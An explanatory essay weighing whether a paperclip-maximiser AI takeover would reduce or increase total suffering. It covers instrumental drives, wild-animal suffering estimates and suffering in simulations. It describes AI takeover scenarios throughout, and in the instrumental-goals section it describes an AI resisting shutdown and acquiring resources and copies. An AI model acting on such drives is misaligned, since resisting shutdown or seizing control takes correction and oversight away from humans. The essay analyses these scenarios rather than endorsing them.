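# Would a takeover by a paperclip maximiser reduce or increase suffering?

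## The thought experiment and the question about suffering

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Writers on AI risk use it as a stand-in for any powerful machine that is indifferent to sentient beings. In the usual story, the machine becomes far more capable than people, takes control from them, and turns the Earth and then much of space into paperclips and paperclip factories, leaving no survivors. An AI that takes control from humans in this way and pursues goals they did not intend is called a rogue AI.

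Most discussion of the story considers only human extinction. But the Earth also holds enormous numbers of wild animals, many of which starve, fall ill or are killed by predators soon after birth, and other planets may hold more. A machine that turned their habitats into factories would end those lives too, so a takeover might reduce suffering in the universe. Or the machine might create new suffering while making paperclips, possibly far more than it removed.

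Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A mouse in pain is sentient, but a thermostat presumably isn't. Wild-animal suffering is the suffering of animals living outside human control, from hunger, disease, injury, predation and early death. Here it includes the suffering of any such animals on other planets. An s-risk is a risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. A takeover that killed everyone and left only unfeeling machinery would cause extinction, with no suffering afterwards. One that filled the galaxy with suffering minds would be the kind of disaster meant by "s-risk", even if it also wiped out every wild animal.

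### Where the paperclips came from

The standard source for the thought experiment is *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), a short conference paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. In listing ways artificial minds might differ from human ones, Bostrom thought it perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as manufacturing paperclips, and to resist any attempt to change it. He later described a well-meaning team of programmers who get the goal system wrong, so that the machine starts converting the Earth, then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

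Two other remarks in the same paper are relevant to suffering, though Bostrom didn't connect them with paperclips. He left open whether an artificial intellect would be conscious, and added that its inner life, if it had one, might be quite unlike ours. He also pointed out that artificial minds are software, so once the first exists, another copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it. They could soon exist in great numbers, although he allowed that efficiency might favour one big intellect over many small ones.

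It is unclear who thought of the example first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, mentioned a hostile AI devoted to manufacturing paperclips in a March 2003 message to the Extropians, a futurist mailing list. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on the idea, credits him. An earlier wording in the revision history of the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* traced the example to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and the LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* credited Bostrom. The dates don't settle the matter, because Bostrom's paper appeared the same year and he must have written it some time before.

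Bostrom and Yudkowsky also tell the story differently. In Bostrom's version, the programmers give the machine the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said that he had another failure in mind, in which the designers give the AI some other goal but its internal processes settle on something that looks random from outside, such as making tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. The difference matters little for suffering, since the machine's final goal doesn't include sentient beings in either version. It does suggest that the paperclips themselves aren't very important.

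### Any goal, and harm without malice

The example was meant to support two claims. The first is that high intelligence does not bring good values with it. In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) called this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. People tend to feel that a very intelligent system could not care about something as stupid as paperclips, and the example makes that feeling explicit so that one can argue against it.

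The other claim is that a machine can do enormous harm without any ill will. A precise definition makes this easier to see. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gives the machine a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, higher for outcomes it prefers) that is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts. If the paperclips last t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ seconds, then

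U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

and the machine always takes the action that it expects to give the largest U. Human lives do not appear in the sum, which is why the machine would take people apart if it had a use for the material. As Yudkowsky's entry puts it, "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". The point about atoms is older than the paperclips, as it happens. When another member of the Extropians list doubted that a superintelligence would be concerned with anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms, Bostrom (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, asked why not.

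A paperclip maximiser's goal also gives no weight to suffering. Suppose one plan yields a billion paperclips and hurts nobody, while another yields a billion and one but leaves a million animals in agony. The machine would choose the second plan. If the painless plan yielded the extra paperclip instead, the machine would choose that one. So we can't tell from the goal alone whether a takeover would raise or lower suffering. That depends on which methods make the most paperclips and whether those methods involve anything that can suffer.

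### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. The usual reference is *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro's running example is a chess robot. Even a robot whose only goal is to play chess, which sounds harmless, has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this argument, while many clever adults resisted it.

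Omohundro (2009) derives the other drives in the same way in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008. He starts with self-improvement, which helps a system because more efficient algorithms let it do better at its goal for the rest of its existence. The system will also protect its goal, because a future self with a different goal would stop working on the present one. And it will acquire space, time, free energy and matter, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them.

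Omohundro uses an argument from economics to explain why we should expect a machine to maximise something. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, burning fuel without ever ending up better off by its own preferences, and others can exploit it for money. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent avoids this kind of loss only if it behaves as though it were maximising some utility function. Omohundro concludes that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself will tend to remove such flaws, provided the repair doesn't take too many resources.

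He allows for exceptions. If the chess robot's goal is to maximise an internal counter of games won, it can raise the counter without playing chess, so the paperclip story needs a machine whose goal concerns real paperclips. A more troubling exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, arises in conflicts. An agent may gain by adding a desire for retribution to its own utility function and showing its opponent the change, because this makes its threat believable. An agent that began with no interest in harming anyone could acquire one this way.

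*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text on Omohundro's website, adds copies to the list. A system can protect itself by replicating or building proxy agents that serve its goals, and scattering them so that no single loss matters much. Money would also be useful to the chess robot for buying chess books and hiring tutors.

The same reasoning would lead a paperclip maximiser to much bigger plans. In Yudkowsky's account, it would seek matter and energy, build technology for colonising galaxies, and do whatever science it needed to design that technology well. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the general pattern, in which agents with very different final goals pursue similar intermediate ones.

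Both sides of the dispute about suffering rest on this argument. The machine's drive for matter and energy is the reason to think it would destroy the habitats of wild animals, on Earth and elsewhere, and its drive for knowledge, security and helpers is the reason to think it might create new creatures or programs that suffer. It would be odd to accept the first inference and dismiss the second, but the first is more secure. Using up a planet's surface kills whatever lives there, more or less by definition. A drive for knowledge implies only that the machine would investigate things, and we would need further argument to show that its investigations would hurt anyone.

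### Tomasik's exchange with the optimist

Brian Tomasik, an essayist whose main ethical concern is to reduce suffering, set out the question about suffering in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011), which is mostly about whether humans would increase suffering by spreading through space. He first wrote down its scenarios in December 2011, in answer to a question from Rob Wiblin, and kept revising the text until July 2019. He mentioned paperclips in passing in additions he made in December 2012, and in March 2013 he added a passage on how a paperclip maximiser would affect the total amount of suffering.

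Tomasik considers the objection that a paperclip maximiser spreading through the galaxy would reduce total suffering, because it would wipe out wild extraterrestrial animals without causing any more. He replies "Maybe", but adds that a paperclip maximiser with general intelligence would do more than cover the solar system with paperclips, because it would have other things to do first.

Tomasik's list of those other things has changed between versions. In March 2013 he referred directly to the basic AI drives and listed science, learning about other minds by simulating them, conflict, and possibly suffering subroutines. A suffering subroutine is a component of a larger computation that itself suffers, though nobody intended it to. The simulations worry him because some might be sentient simulations, which model a creature in enough detail that it has experiences. He ended by saying it wasn't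 obvious whether such a machine would be better or worse than a "friendly" AI, one that shares humane values.

The later text keeps science and subroutines and adds laboratory experiments on sentient creatures. It also adds a workforce, because the machine would need many intelligent and potentially sentient robots to run its factories, energy harvesters and mines, along with scientists and engineers to design them. The passage no longer includes conflict, although elsewhere in the essay Tomasik still imagines AIs simulating wars in fine detail.

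The later version also gives a less uniform verdict, saying that some paperclip maximisers might cause significantly more suffering than a friendly AI, since they would presumably be less humane, and that others might cause less. He singles out machines with "minimizing" goals, such as preventing cancer or death, presumably because the surest way to have no cancer is to have no bodies. The wiki entry on squiggle maximisers gives the similar example of an optimiser that eliminates cancer by vaporising all humans.

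Tomasik does not claim that a takeover would increase suffering. He gives no quantities in the passage, and says only that the machine would "possibly" run suffering subroutines and that its robots are "potentially" sentient. He does show that the objection rests on an unsupported assumption that a paperclip maximiser adds no suffering of its own. The blogger Venkat Arun makes a similar point with a different argument. He writes that "a barren objective does not necessarily produce a barren world", suggesting that relentless paperclip production might bring about exploration, conflict, evolution and perhaps culture as side effects.

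The paperclip maximiser is a toy model. Bostrom called his 2003 paper a "cartoonish sketch", and according to the wiki entry, paperclips were chosen partly because nobody is at all likely to build such a machine. Tomasik also uses the name loosely, and in the later version a paperclip maximiser is "an unconstrained automation or optimization process". The model is useful because it isolates one feature, indifference, and lets one ask what follows from that alone, but it leaves open how closely any real AI would resemble it.

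### Three questions that are easy to run together

"Would a takeover reduce suffering?" can mean at least three things, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different ones.

The question can mean whether a takeover would lead to less suffering than if the world carried on as it is. In an invented example, the present world would contain 100 units of suffering from now on, and a paperclip maximiser would end all of that but produce 60 units of its own. Total suffering would fall. Nobody knows the real figures, so in practice one has to compare expected amounts, and a small chance of something terrible can outweigh a likely improvement. If the maximiser has a 90% chance of producing 10 units and a 10% chance of producing 2,000, suffering will probably fall, but the expected amount is 209 units, more than double the 100 expected without a takeover.

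The question can also mean whether a takeover would lead to less suffering than whatever would otherwise happen. The world will not stay as it is, and the likely alternative is a human-controlled future in which advanced AI carries out human goals. That future could contain more or less suffering than the present. Bostrom listed "unnecessary suffering of all kinds" among the things that a well-designed superintelligence could eliminate. Tomasik worries that humans would spread wildlife to other planets and run simulations of their own. If humans would reduce the total to 20 units, the takeover that produces 60 is the worse outcome for suffering, even though it improves on the present. A takeover that produced 150 would be worse than the present, but it would still count as a reduction if humans would otherwise raise the total to 500.

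The remaining question is whether less suffering would make the takeover a better outcome. This is an ethical question that no fact about robots or simulations can answer. If only suffering matters, less of it is better, but that does not necessarily follow for someone who also counts happiness or thinks it wrong to kill people whatever the consequences. Tomasik separates the two issues when he estimates the effects of space colonisation. He says that he is referring only to total suffering, and he grants in a footnote that colonisation would plausibly increase happiness too. He does not recommend letting a rogue AI loose. Instead, he advises people who share his concern to cooperate with those who want to settle space, and to ask in return for stronger safeguards against future suffering.

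## The case that a takeover would reduce suffering

Tomasik's optimist makes the argument in a single question about extraterrestrial animals. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. The lives of wild animals contain an enormous amount of suffering.
2. A paperclip maximiser would destroy the Earth's biosphere, because it could use the materials and energy.
3. It would do the same on any other planet with animals.
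4. Its own machinery would feel nothing.

If all four claims are true, a takeover would remove a great deal of suffering and add none. The claim about machinery is stronger than the argument needs, since total suffering would also fall if the machines suffered only a little. The claims about animals also need support, because a takeover wouldn't reduce suffering much if the animals' lives contained little of it or if the takeover left the animals where they are.

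### Who has defended it

Very few people seem to defend the whole argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), Tomasik attributes it to "popular imagination" and replies "Not necessarily". But he accepts the reasoning on a smaller scale. He thinks that building an art gallery on a field benefits ants on the whole, even though it crushes the ants there, because their lives contain so much suffering.

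The person who comes closest to defending this case may be a commenter in *Alice and Bob on big-picture worldviews*, an online discussion among effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good). The commenter compares a future in which people use advanced AI for the good of humans and animals with one in which the technology ends up indifferent to both. The commenter expects wild animals to disappear in either case, because keeping them around takes resources. This supports the claim that wild-animal suffering would end, but the commenter still considers the indifferent future much worse, because human welfare matters so much.

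Others in the discussion disagreed about total suffering. One, from the Foundational Research Institute, wrote that people there expected paperclip maximisers to create a lot of suffering. Another expected any all-powerful AI that didn't specifically object to suffering to produce far more than the "one planetful" that exists now.

*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the end of all life on Earth could be good if the present world is bad on balance and would otherwise continue as it is.

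### How many wild animals there are

The argument that nature contains vast suffering starts with the number of wild animals. Two friends of Tomasik tried to estimate it in *The Case for Reducing Wild-Animal Suffering* (2015), a draft that they never finished. For birds, they multiplied the area of each kind of habitat by a published density, such as 1,250 birds per square kilometre of tropical rainforest, and they counted deserts and tundra as empty. They then used the bird count to estimate the number of other land vertebrates. A survey in one rainforest had found about one reptile for every four 25-square-metre plots, or 10,236 per square kilometre, which is roughly eight times the density of birds. They assumed the same ratio everywhere else. For fish, they multiplied a total mass of a billion tonnes by about 13,000 fish per tonne.

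| Group | Estimated number alive at one time | Per living human (at 7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds | 60 billion | 9 |
| Land mammals | 140 billion | 19 |
| Land reptiles | 490 billion | 69 |
| Land amphibians | 730 billion | 104 |
| Fish | 13 trillion | 1,900 |
| Insects | 10¹⁸ | 140 million |
| Copepods | 10¹⁸ | 140 million |

These figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The reptile figure may be even less accurate, since a ratio from a rainforest is unlikely to hold on a cold grassland. But even large errors wouldn't change the general picture, because insects alone outnumber all the vertebrates in the table by about 70,000 to one. Copepods, the tiny crustaceans that make up most animal plankton, are about as numerous as insects.

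The total amount of suffering depends heavily on whether very small animals such as zooplankton can suffer, and nobody knows whether they can. In a survey sent to about thirty specialists in pain perception and related fields, all twelve who replied rated it extremely likely that mammals can suffer. Suffering in zooplankton is described in the draft as very unlikely.

Tomasik (2015), in *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, handles uncertainty about whether insects suffer by multiplying the probability of suffering by its amount. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1% chance that insects suffer, and that an insect's suffering would count for a ten-thousandth as much as a bird's because its brain is so much smaller. Then 10¹⁸ insects would count for as much as 10¹² birds, which is close to the number of all land vertebrates. If either discount were a thousand times steeper,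 the insects could be ignored. Tomasik calls the expected suffering vast but concedes that a discount for brain size would weaken the point.

### Why most of them die young

Tomasik gives examples of how wild animals suffer. A lioness's teeth are too short to reach the major blood vessels in a zebra's neck, so she clamps its windpipe shut, and the zebra takes five or six minutes to die. A bird with salmonellosis may shiver, stagger and go blind before it dies. Fear can also have lasting effects. In a laboratory study, mice that had faced a predator still had trouble with memory tests nearly four weeks later.

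But adult zebras and birds are a tiny minority of the animals ever born. If each pair in a fish species leaves 5,000 eggs over its lifetime and the population is stable, on average two survive to breed, one to replace each parent. The other 4,998, or 99.96%, die first. The assumption of stability is hard to avoid over long periods, because if four survived instead of two, the population would double every generation and be a billion times larger after thirty.

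The figure of 5,000 isn't extreme. Tomasik quotes the writer Fred Hapgood, who gives lifetime totals of about 1,000 young for a mouse, 20,000 for a trout and a million or more for a cod. Biologists have traditionally called this strategy of having many short-lived offspring r-selection. Tomasik argues that a typical member of such a species lives for a few days or weeks and then dies, possibly painfully, which leaves little time for enough pleasure to make up for that death.

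The amount of suffering depends on how many of the 4,998 can suffer by the time they die, because an egg eaten on its first day presumably feels nothing. Suppose that a tenth can, that each of their deaths involves one unit of suffering, and that the two survivors enjoy 100 units of happiness each. Ignoring everything else, the brood's lives contain about 500 units of suffering and 200 of happiness. If only one in a hundred can suffer in time, suffering falls to about 50 units, which is less than the happiness.

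Tomasik offers two reasons to think that many of the young are conscious. According to a 2005 report by the European Food Safety Authority, fish and amphibians that are well developed at hatching will have had the potential for awareness for some time beforehand. Embryos of many egg-laying species can also hatch early when they sense vibrations like those of a predator. He concludes that a "nontrivial fraction" may be conscious when they die. The evidence hardly supports a stronger conclusion, because most fish and amphibians are not well developed when they hatch, according to the same report, and these groups include many of the species with the largest broods. An embryo might also respond to vibrations without feeling anything.

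### Ng's model and its correction

For over twenty years, people who thought that suffering outweighs happiness in nature could also point to a mathematical argument. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng published it in 1995, and he later helped to correct it, in a paper with Zach Groff. As Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom*, explain, the model treats feelings as rewards and punishments that evolution has to pay for, perhaps in energy or in brain chemicals. Animals that reproduce feel enjoyment E, animals that fail to reproduce feel suffering S, and there are n failures for every success. Natural selection makes success feel as different from failure as it can within a fixed budget M:

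maximise E(c) + S(d), subject to c + nd = M

Here c is the cost of one successful animal's enjoyment and d is the cost of one failed animal's suffering. The budget includes d n times because n animals fail for each one that succeeds. At the best allocation,

S′(d) = nE′(c)

which means that a little extra spending on suffering must produce n times as much feeling as the same spending on enjoyment. If returns diminish, evolution will therefore spend less on each failure than on each success, and the more common failure is, the milder it will feel compared with success.

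Ng accepted that failures would be milder but thought their number would more than offset this. He used a geometrical figure to argue that total suffering, nS, must exceed total enjoyment, E, if the two functions have the same shape and returns diminish. He called this result the Buddhist Premise.

It turned out to be wrong. Suppose that spending c produces cᵃ units of feeling, where a lies between 0 and 1 so that returns diminish. Solving the equation above gives

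nS/E = n^((1 − 2a)/(1 − a))

so suffering predominates if a is below ½ and enjoyment predominates if a is above it. In the fish example there are 4,998 failures and two successes, which makes n equal to 2,499. With a = ¼, total suffering is about 184 times total enjoyment. With a = ¾, a case that Groff and Ng use as their counterexample, total enjoyment is more than six million times total suffering. Both curves satisfy Ng's original conditions.

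In the corrected version, suffering is sure to predominate if the square of each function also has diminishing returns. Groff and Ng know of no biological evidence on whether it does. They also try a logarithmic curve, because human perception tends to work that way. People who can tell a 10 cm line from an 11 cm one, for instance, can't tell 100 cm from 101 cm. Under this assumption, however much failures outnumber successes, either suffering or enjoyment can predominate, depending on the size of the budget. A bigger budget, which might correspond to more intense experience, shifts the balance towards suffering. Groff and Ng conclude that evolutionary theory alone should leave us agnostic.

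In his blog post *How much do wild animals suffer* (Freitas-Groff 2019), Groff stressed that the correction does not show that enjoyment predominates. He also noted that many writings on wild animals cite several sources for the claim that suffering predominates, but those sources all cite Ng's original 1995 paper.

Some people may now be reading too much into the correction. In *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, Lukas Gloor (2026) argues against the idea that evolution would make common, unavoidable suffering milder because intense pain is wasted on an animal that can't escape. He recommends either staying uncertain or studying the lives of representative animals directly. The model's assumption that evolution can set the pain of failure separately from the pleasure of success does seem odd, because a newly hatched fish has the same nervous system whether it will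 be one of the two survivors or one of the 4,998 that die. Tomasik, following Richard Dawkins, adds that once death is inevitable, natural selection can't limit how bad it feels.

### The case for positive wild lives

In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023), the philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit challenge the main lines of evidence that suffering dominates in nature, and they develop a more positive view. One of their arguments, as summarised in Faunalytics' *Wild Animals Can Live Positive Lives*, is that many predators kill fairly quickly, and an injured animal may go into a state of shock that numbs the pain so that it can flee. If so, being hunted may be less painful than it looks.

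Shock might help a zebra during its five or six minutes under the lioness, but it is less clear what it would do for an animal that starves or dies slowly of an infection. Browning and Veit don't claim to have settled the matter. They write in the abstract of *Positive wild animal welfare* (2023) that until scientists can better measure welfare in the wild, the debate can only rest on intuitions, which "can just as easily go in either direction".

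The argument that a takeover would reduce suffering depends on the amount of pain, whereas much of this dispute is about the balance of pleasure and pain. If two forests each contain 100 units of suffering, but one contains 50 units of happiness and the other 500, life is bad on balance in the first and good in the second. A machine that levelled either forest would still prevent the same 100 units of suffering. Someone who believes that most wild animals have good lives can therefore accept that their suffering is vast. Tomasik similarly writes that, however good or bad life in the wild is overall, many animals undoubtedly go through dreadful experiences.

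Some of the arguments also affect the amount of suffering. If shock dulls the pain of predation, or if most hatchlings die before they can feel anything, a takeover would remove less suffering. Claims that animals enjoy play, food or sunshine change only the balance between pleasure and suffering. Even on the sceptical assumptions about hatchlings and insects, the remaining total is large by human standards, because there are roughly 200 land vertebrates and 1,900 fish for every person.

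### Would the machine destroy the Earth's biosphere?

The pseudonymous plex (2024), in *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI, at least nature will continue, right?*, argues that people are wrong to expect nature to recover after AI kills everyone, as it might after a nuclear war. A superintelligence would still be there, using the same sunlight and atoms that plants and animals need. It would also have little reason to leave the planet intact. Millions of tonnes of rock and magma lie beneath each square metre of the surface, so a machine that needed matter might mine the entire Earth to build structures in space that capture much of the Sun's output.

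The argument that a takeover would reduce suffering is very strong for Yudkowsky's version of the machine, which always prefers one more paperclip. The killing might be painful, but every animal alive at the time would have died anyway, often badly, and no later generations would be born to suffer.

Other kinds of rogue AI might behave differently. In the discussion below the article, plex put the chance that nature survives a takeover that kills every human at less than 0.1%. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had objected that the article was too confident, guessed about 1%. He argued that many people value conservation and that it might be a fairly simple goal to give an AI. A system that had picked up some human values might therefore preserve the Earth's wildlife, giving up one planet out of the great many it could expect to control.

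Both estimates assume that no humans survive. For takeovers that kill most people but not all, Cotton-Barratt put the chance that nature survives at tens of percentage points. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, thought a takeover was unlikely to kill everyone, because the AI might be very slightly kind or might have reasons to trade. A pure paperclip maximiser has no kindness, but it could in principle spare a planet in exchange for enough paperclips. So nature may be much more likely to survive a takeover than to survive human extinction by AI.

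A commenter on *The next existential catastrophe is likelier than not to wipe off all ...*, a post about the end of animal sentience on Earth, expects many intelligent animals to survive even if AI kills every human. The commenter admits that this expectation could be as mistaken as that of a chimp who feels safe from humans up a tree because it doesn't understand guns.

Tomasik mentions in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay that the machine might also keep specimens. Frozen tissue and stored genomes can't suffer. Living animals could, but even a million captive ones would be a negligible fraction of the trillions in the wild, unless the machine had some reason to breed them in large numbers.

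A bigger problem for the argument is that an AI might kill humans and then not expand, which could leave more wild-animal suffering than there would otherwise have been. It might see people as a threat, for example, and have a goal that it can satisfy with a few buildings full of computers. Wildlife would then carry on and might well increase. Tomasik thinks that many human activities have probably reduced wild-animal suffering by destroying habitats, and with people gone, much of that land would grow wild again. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* gives a different reason to regret this outcome. If only humans could ever have ended the suffering of wild animals, an extinction that spared nature would remove that chance.

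The Sun is slowly getting brighter, which also limits how much suffering the destruction of Earth's biosphere could prevent. In roughly a billion years, the planet will probably be too hot for animals whatever anyone does. If populations stayed at today's levels until then, a takeover could prevent at most about 10²⁷ insect-years and 10²² fish-years of life.

### Animals on other planets

The optimist can claim a larger reduction only by counting suffering beyond the Earth. Tomasik notes that nobody has found life on any other planet, and says that most extraterrestrial life would probably resemble bacteria or plants. He says even intelligent aliens might lack the emotions that make suffering matter to us, although he thinks it moderately likely that intelligent civilisations tend to be conscious.

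The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying single best guesses for each step, such as the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord replaced these guesses with ranges that reflect how little anyone knows, and they found a substantial probability that we are alone in the galaxy. On their account, there can be a good chance that no other civilisations exist even when the average number is high.

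Suppose, for example, that there is a 50% chance that the machine could reach 1,000 other planets with animals and a 50% chance that it could reach none. The expected number is 500, so someone who multiplies probabilities by amounts will conclude that nearly all the suffering a takeover could prevent is on other planets. But there is a 50% chance that a takeover could prevent no suffering beyond Earth.

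Animals need fewer unlikely evolutionary steps than civilisations do, so they could be common even if ours is the only civilisation. In his 2015 paper, Tomasik infers that if intelligence like ours rarely evolves but sentience is not rare, most extraterrestrials are probably at the level of the smallest and shortest-lived creatures on Earth. That would strengthen the case that a takeover would reduce suffering, since such creatures may live in huge numbers and die young. However, their capacity to suffer is also the most in doubt.

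The reduction in suffering would also be smaller if aliens were going to settle the same part of space later and use up its planets themselves. A paperclip maximiser would then prevent only the suffering that would have occurred between its arrival and theirs. Tomasik finds it hard to put the probability of such settlers above 75%, given the uncertainty about the Fermi paradox. The case for a large reduction is therefore strongest if animals are common in the universe, many of them can suffer, and no other civilisation would later use up their planets.

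## Experiments, simulations and conflict

Tomasik answers the optimist with a dilemma. If the paperclip maximiser is not generally intelligent, he finds it hard to see how it could cause human extinction. He compares it to other catastrophes that could kill many people without wiping out the species. If it is generally intelligent, it will do science as well as make paperclips, and some of its experiments may hurt sentient creatures. The optimist's view therefore requires a machine that is intelligent enough to conquer the galaxy and can do so without harmful research.

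### Could a narrow system do enough damage?

A narrow system does one kind of job, such as playing chess, while a generally intelligent one can handle many kinds, including new ones. The line between them isn't sharp. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik says cognitive science persuaded him that narrow AI differs from brains only in degree, and that broad ability might come from combining many narrow parts. A machine could therefore fall between the two sides of the dilemma.

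Bostrom seems to allow for something like this in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the dangers of very capable AI. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for an online reading group, he thought that an agent with strong skills in only a few narrow areas might be able to spread through space. But he was describing a patient agent with no opponents, and a paperclip maximiser would first have to defeat humanity.

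Tomasik may still be too quick to rule out extinction. A program that can only design viruses might kill every human if it were connected to an automated laboratory that makes whatever it designs. This wouldn't help the optimist, though, because the virus would leave most wild animals on Earth alive and could not reach animals on other planets. To end wild-animal suffering on many planets, a system would have to work under very different conditions on each, and Tomasik thinks setting up factories in such varied places takes general, adaptive intelligence.

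The best example for someone who thinks a takeover would reduce suffering is probably a simple machine that makes copies of itself from whatever matter it touches. It would need no curiosity. But somebody would have to design it and get it to other stars, and nobody knows whether anything so simple could survive on every planet it reached.

The other half of the dilemma also needs an argument, because a paperclip maximiser with the general intelligence to do research would do it only when the results were worth the resources.

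### Why a paperclip maximiser would do research

Suppose the machine can build factories to a familiar design, which always yields 100 paperclips per tonne of ore, or to an untested design, which is equally likely to yield 200 or none. The expected yield is 100 either way. If an experiment can reveal whether the new design works, the machine will use the new design if it works and the familiar one if it doesn't, for an expected yield of 150. The experiment is therefore worth up to 50 paperclips per tonne, even to a machine that doesn't care about knowledge for its own sake.

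A discovery is worth more when the machine can use it in more places. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so a discovery that raised output everywhere by a hundredth of one per cent would add as much output as ten million star systems produce. Gains that large could justify enormous experiments.

Most of the machine's experiments might be about metal, energy and rockets, which can't suffer. But it would also have some reasons to study living things. Tomasik suggests that it might carry out its laboratory experiments before destroying the biosphere. Animals' bodies contain solutions to many engineering problems, such as how to heal a wound or find food in the dark, and the machine might learn from them. It would have no reason to use an anaesthetic unless pain spoiled the results. However, it would no longer need animals such as mice once it had learned what it could from them.

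A paperclip maximiser might also want to know how life begins, because the answer affects how many rivals it should expect in space. Tomasik thinks it might recreate the chemistry, temperature and moisture of various planets in a laboratory, as human scientists do, to see whether life appears. These experiments seem harmless as long as they produce only microbes.

How often life leads to a civilisation is harder to work out in a laboratory, so the machine might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet and count how often intelligent life appears. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, add that it might rerun the history of life on Earth to help locate the "Great Filter", a hypothetical obstacle that stops most lifeless planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. If the simulated animals could feel, each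 run might repeat the wild-animal suffering of Earth's past, even though the machine would have ended that suffering in nature.

Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online reference work, gives two further reasons for an AI to study alien civilisations closely. Some aliens might be nearby but hard to detect. The AI might also suspect that it is inside a simulation and want to know who could be running it.

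### Imagined wars

Tomasik also worries about the simulations that an AI might run to plan for war. Game-playing programs already plan against their opponents using Monte Carlo tree search. The program picks a possible move, simulates a reply and continues the simulated game, partly at random, until one side wins. It records the result and repeats the process thousands of times to estimate how often each move leads to victory. Most runs test the moves that have done well so far, but the program occasionally checks moves it has tested less.

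Tomasik's example is the computer game *Total War: Rome II*, where the imagined actions are so primitive that they matter very little morally. But the outcome of a real war can depend on how soldiers and commanders behave under pressure, so a planner who wants accurate forecasts has a reason to model them in detail. A machine that samples 10,000 continuations for each of 1,000 decisions imagines ten million wars, nearly all of which never happen. If each war contains a thousand combatants detailed enough to feel fear and pain, that makes ten billion suffering combatants.

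Tomasik expects something better to replace this method, though he thinks simulations of some sort will always be important for planning. It is less clear that the combatants would be sentient. Two advanced machines might fight with missiles and unfeeling drones, and an accurate model of their war would contain no soldiers to suffer. But each side would still try to predict the other's decisions, and a good enough model of a sentient enemy might be sentient too.

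### Mind crime

Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mind crime". *Superintelligence 12*, another post from the reading group, explains that mind crime occurs when an AI contains morally relevant computations and treats them badly. In the standard example, an AI simulates human beings to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them.

Yudkowsky had described the problem several years earlier, in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008). He compared predicting people with predicting planets. Astronomers modelled the known planets moment by moment, and deduced that Neptune existed because Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. An AI that tried to predict people accurately might end up modelling them in the same way. A model of this kind, if asked whether it was conscious, would say yes, for much the same reason that the person would. Yudkowsky thought it likely that such models would arise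 automatically in a powerful enough mind that had no objection to creating sentient beings.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that looking for the truth involves considering and discarding many hypotheses. If an AI's hypotheses about people were themselves people, it might create trillions of them and delete each one when the evidence went against it. He was mainly concerned about the deaths, but the amount of suffering depends on how the models feel while they are running. Arbital gives the example of an AI that considers thousands or millions of hypotheses about a man called Fred, who may be unhappy. Each model of a suffering Fred might itself suffer when the AI runs it.

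As a safeguard, Yudkowsky proposed a test that he called a nonperson predicate. It must return 1 for every program that is a person and may return 0 or 1 for any other program, so a result of 0 proves that a program is not a person, but a result of 1 is inconclusive. He admitted that he had no useful test of this kind.

In the discussion below the Arbital entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a capable AI could predict which computations its makers would object to and avoid them. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might have to simulate people to make that prediction. The dispute hardly matters for a paperclip maximiser, which would run a sentient model that gave slightly better forecasts even if it had a perfect test for identifying such models.

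A paperclip maximiser would, however, have little need to predict humans once it had killed them. It might simulate many humans while it was taking control, when it had billions of people to outwit. After that, the simulations would be useful mainly as evidence about how other intelligent creatures might behave.

### How detailed the models would be

Tomasik appeals to the physicist Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility to argue for detailed models. An astronomer can predict an eclipse a century from now without working out where the Moon will be on every day until then, but some processes have no such shortcut, and the only way to learn how they turn out is to go through every step. Tomasik suggests that brains and ecosystems may be too complex to study accurately with simple models, so an AI might have to simulate them in large numbers and in fine detail.

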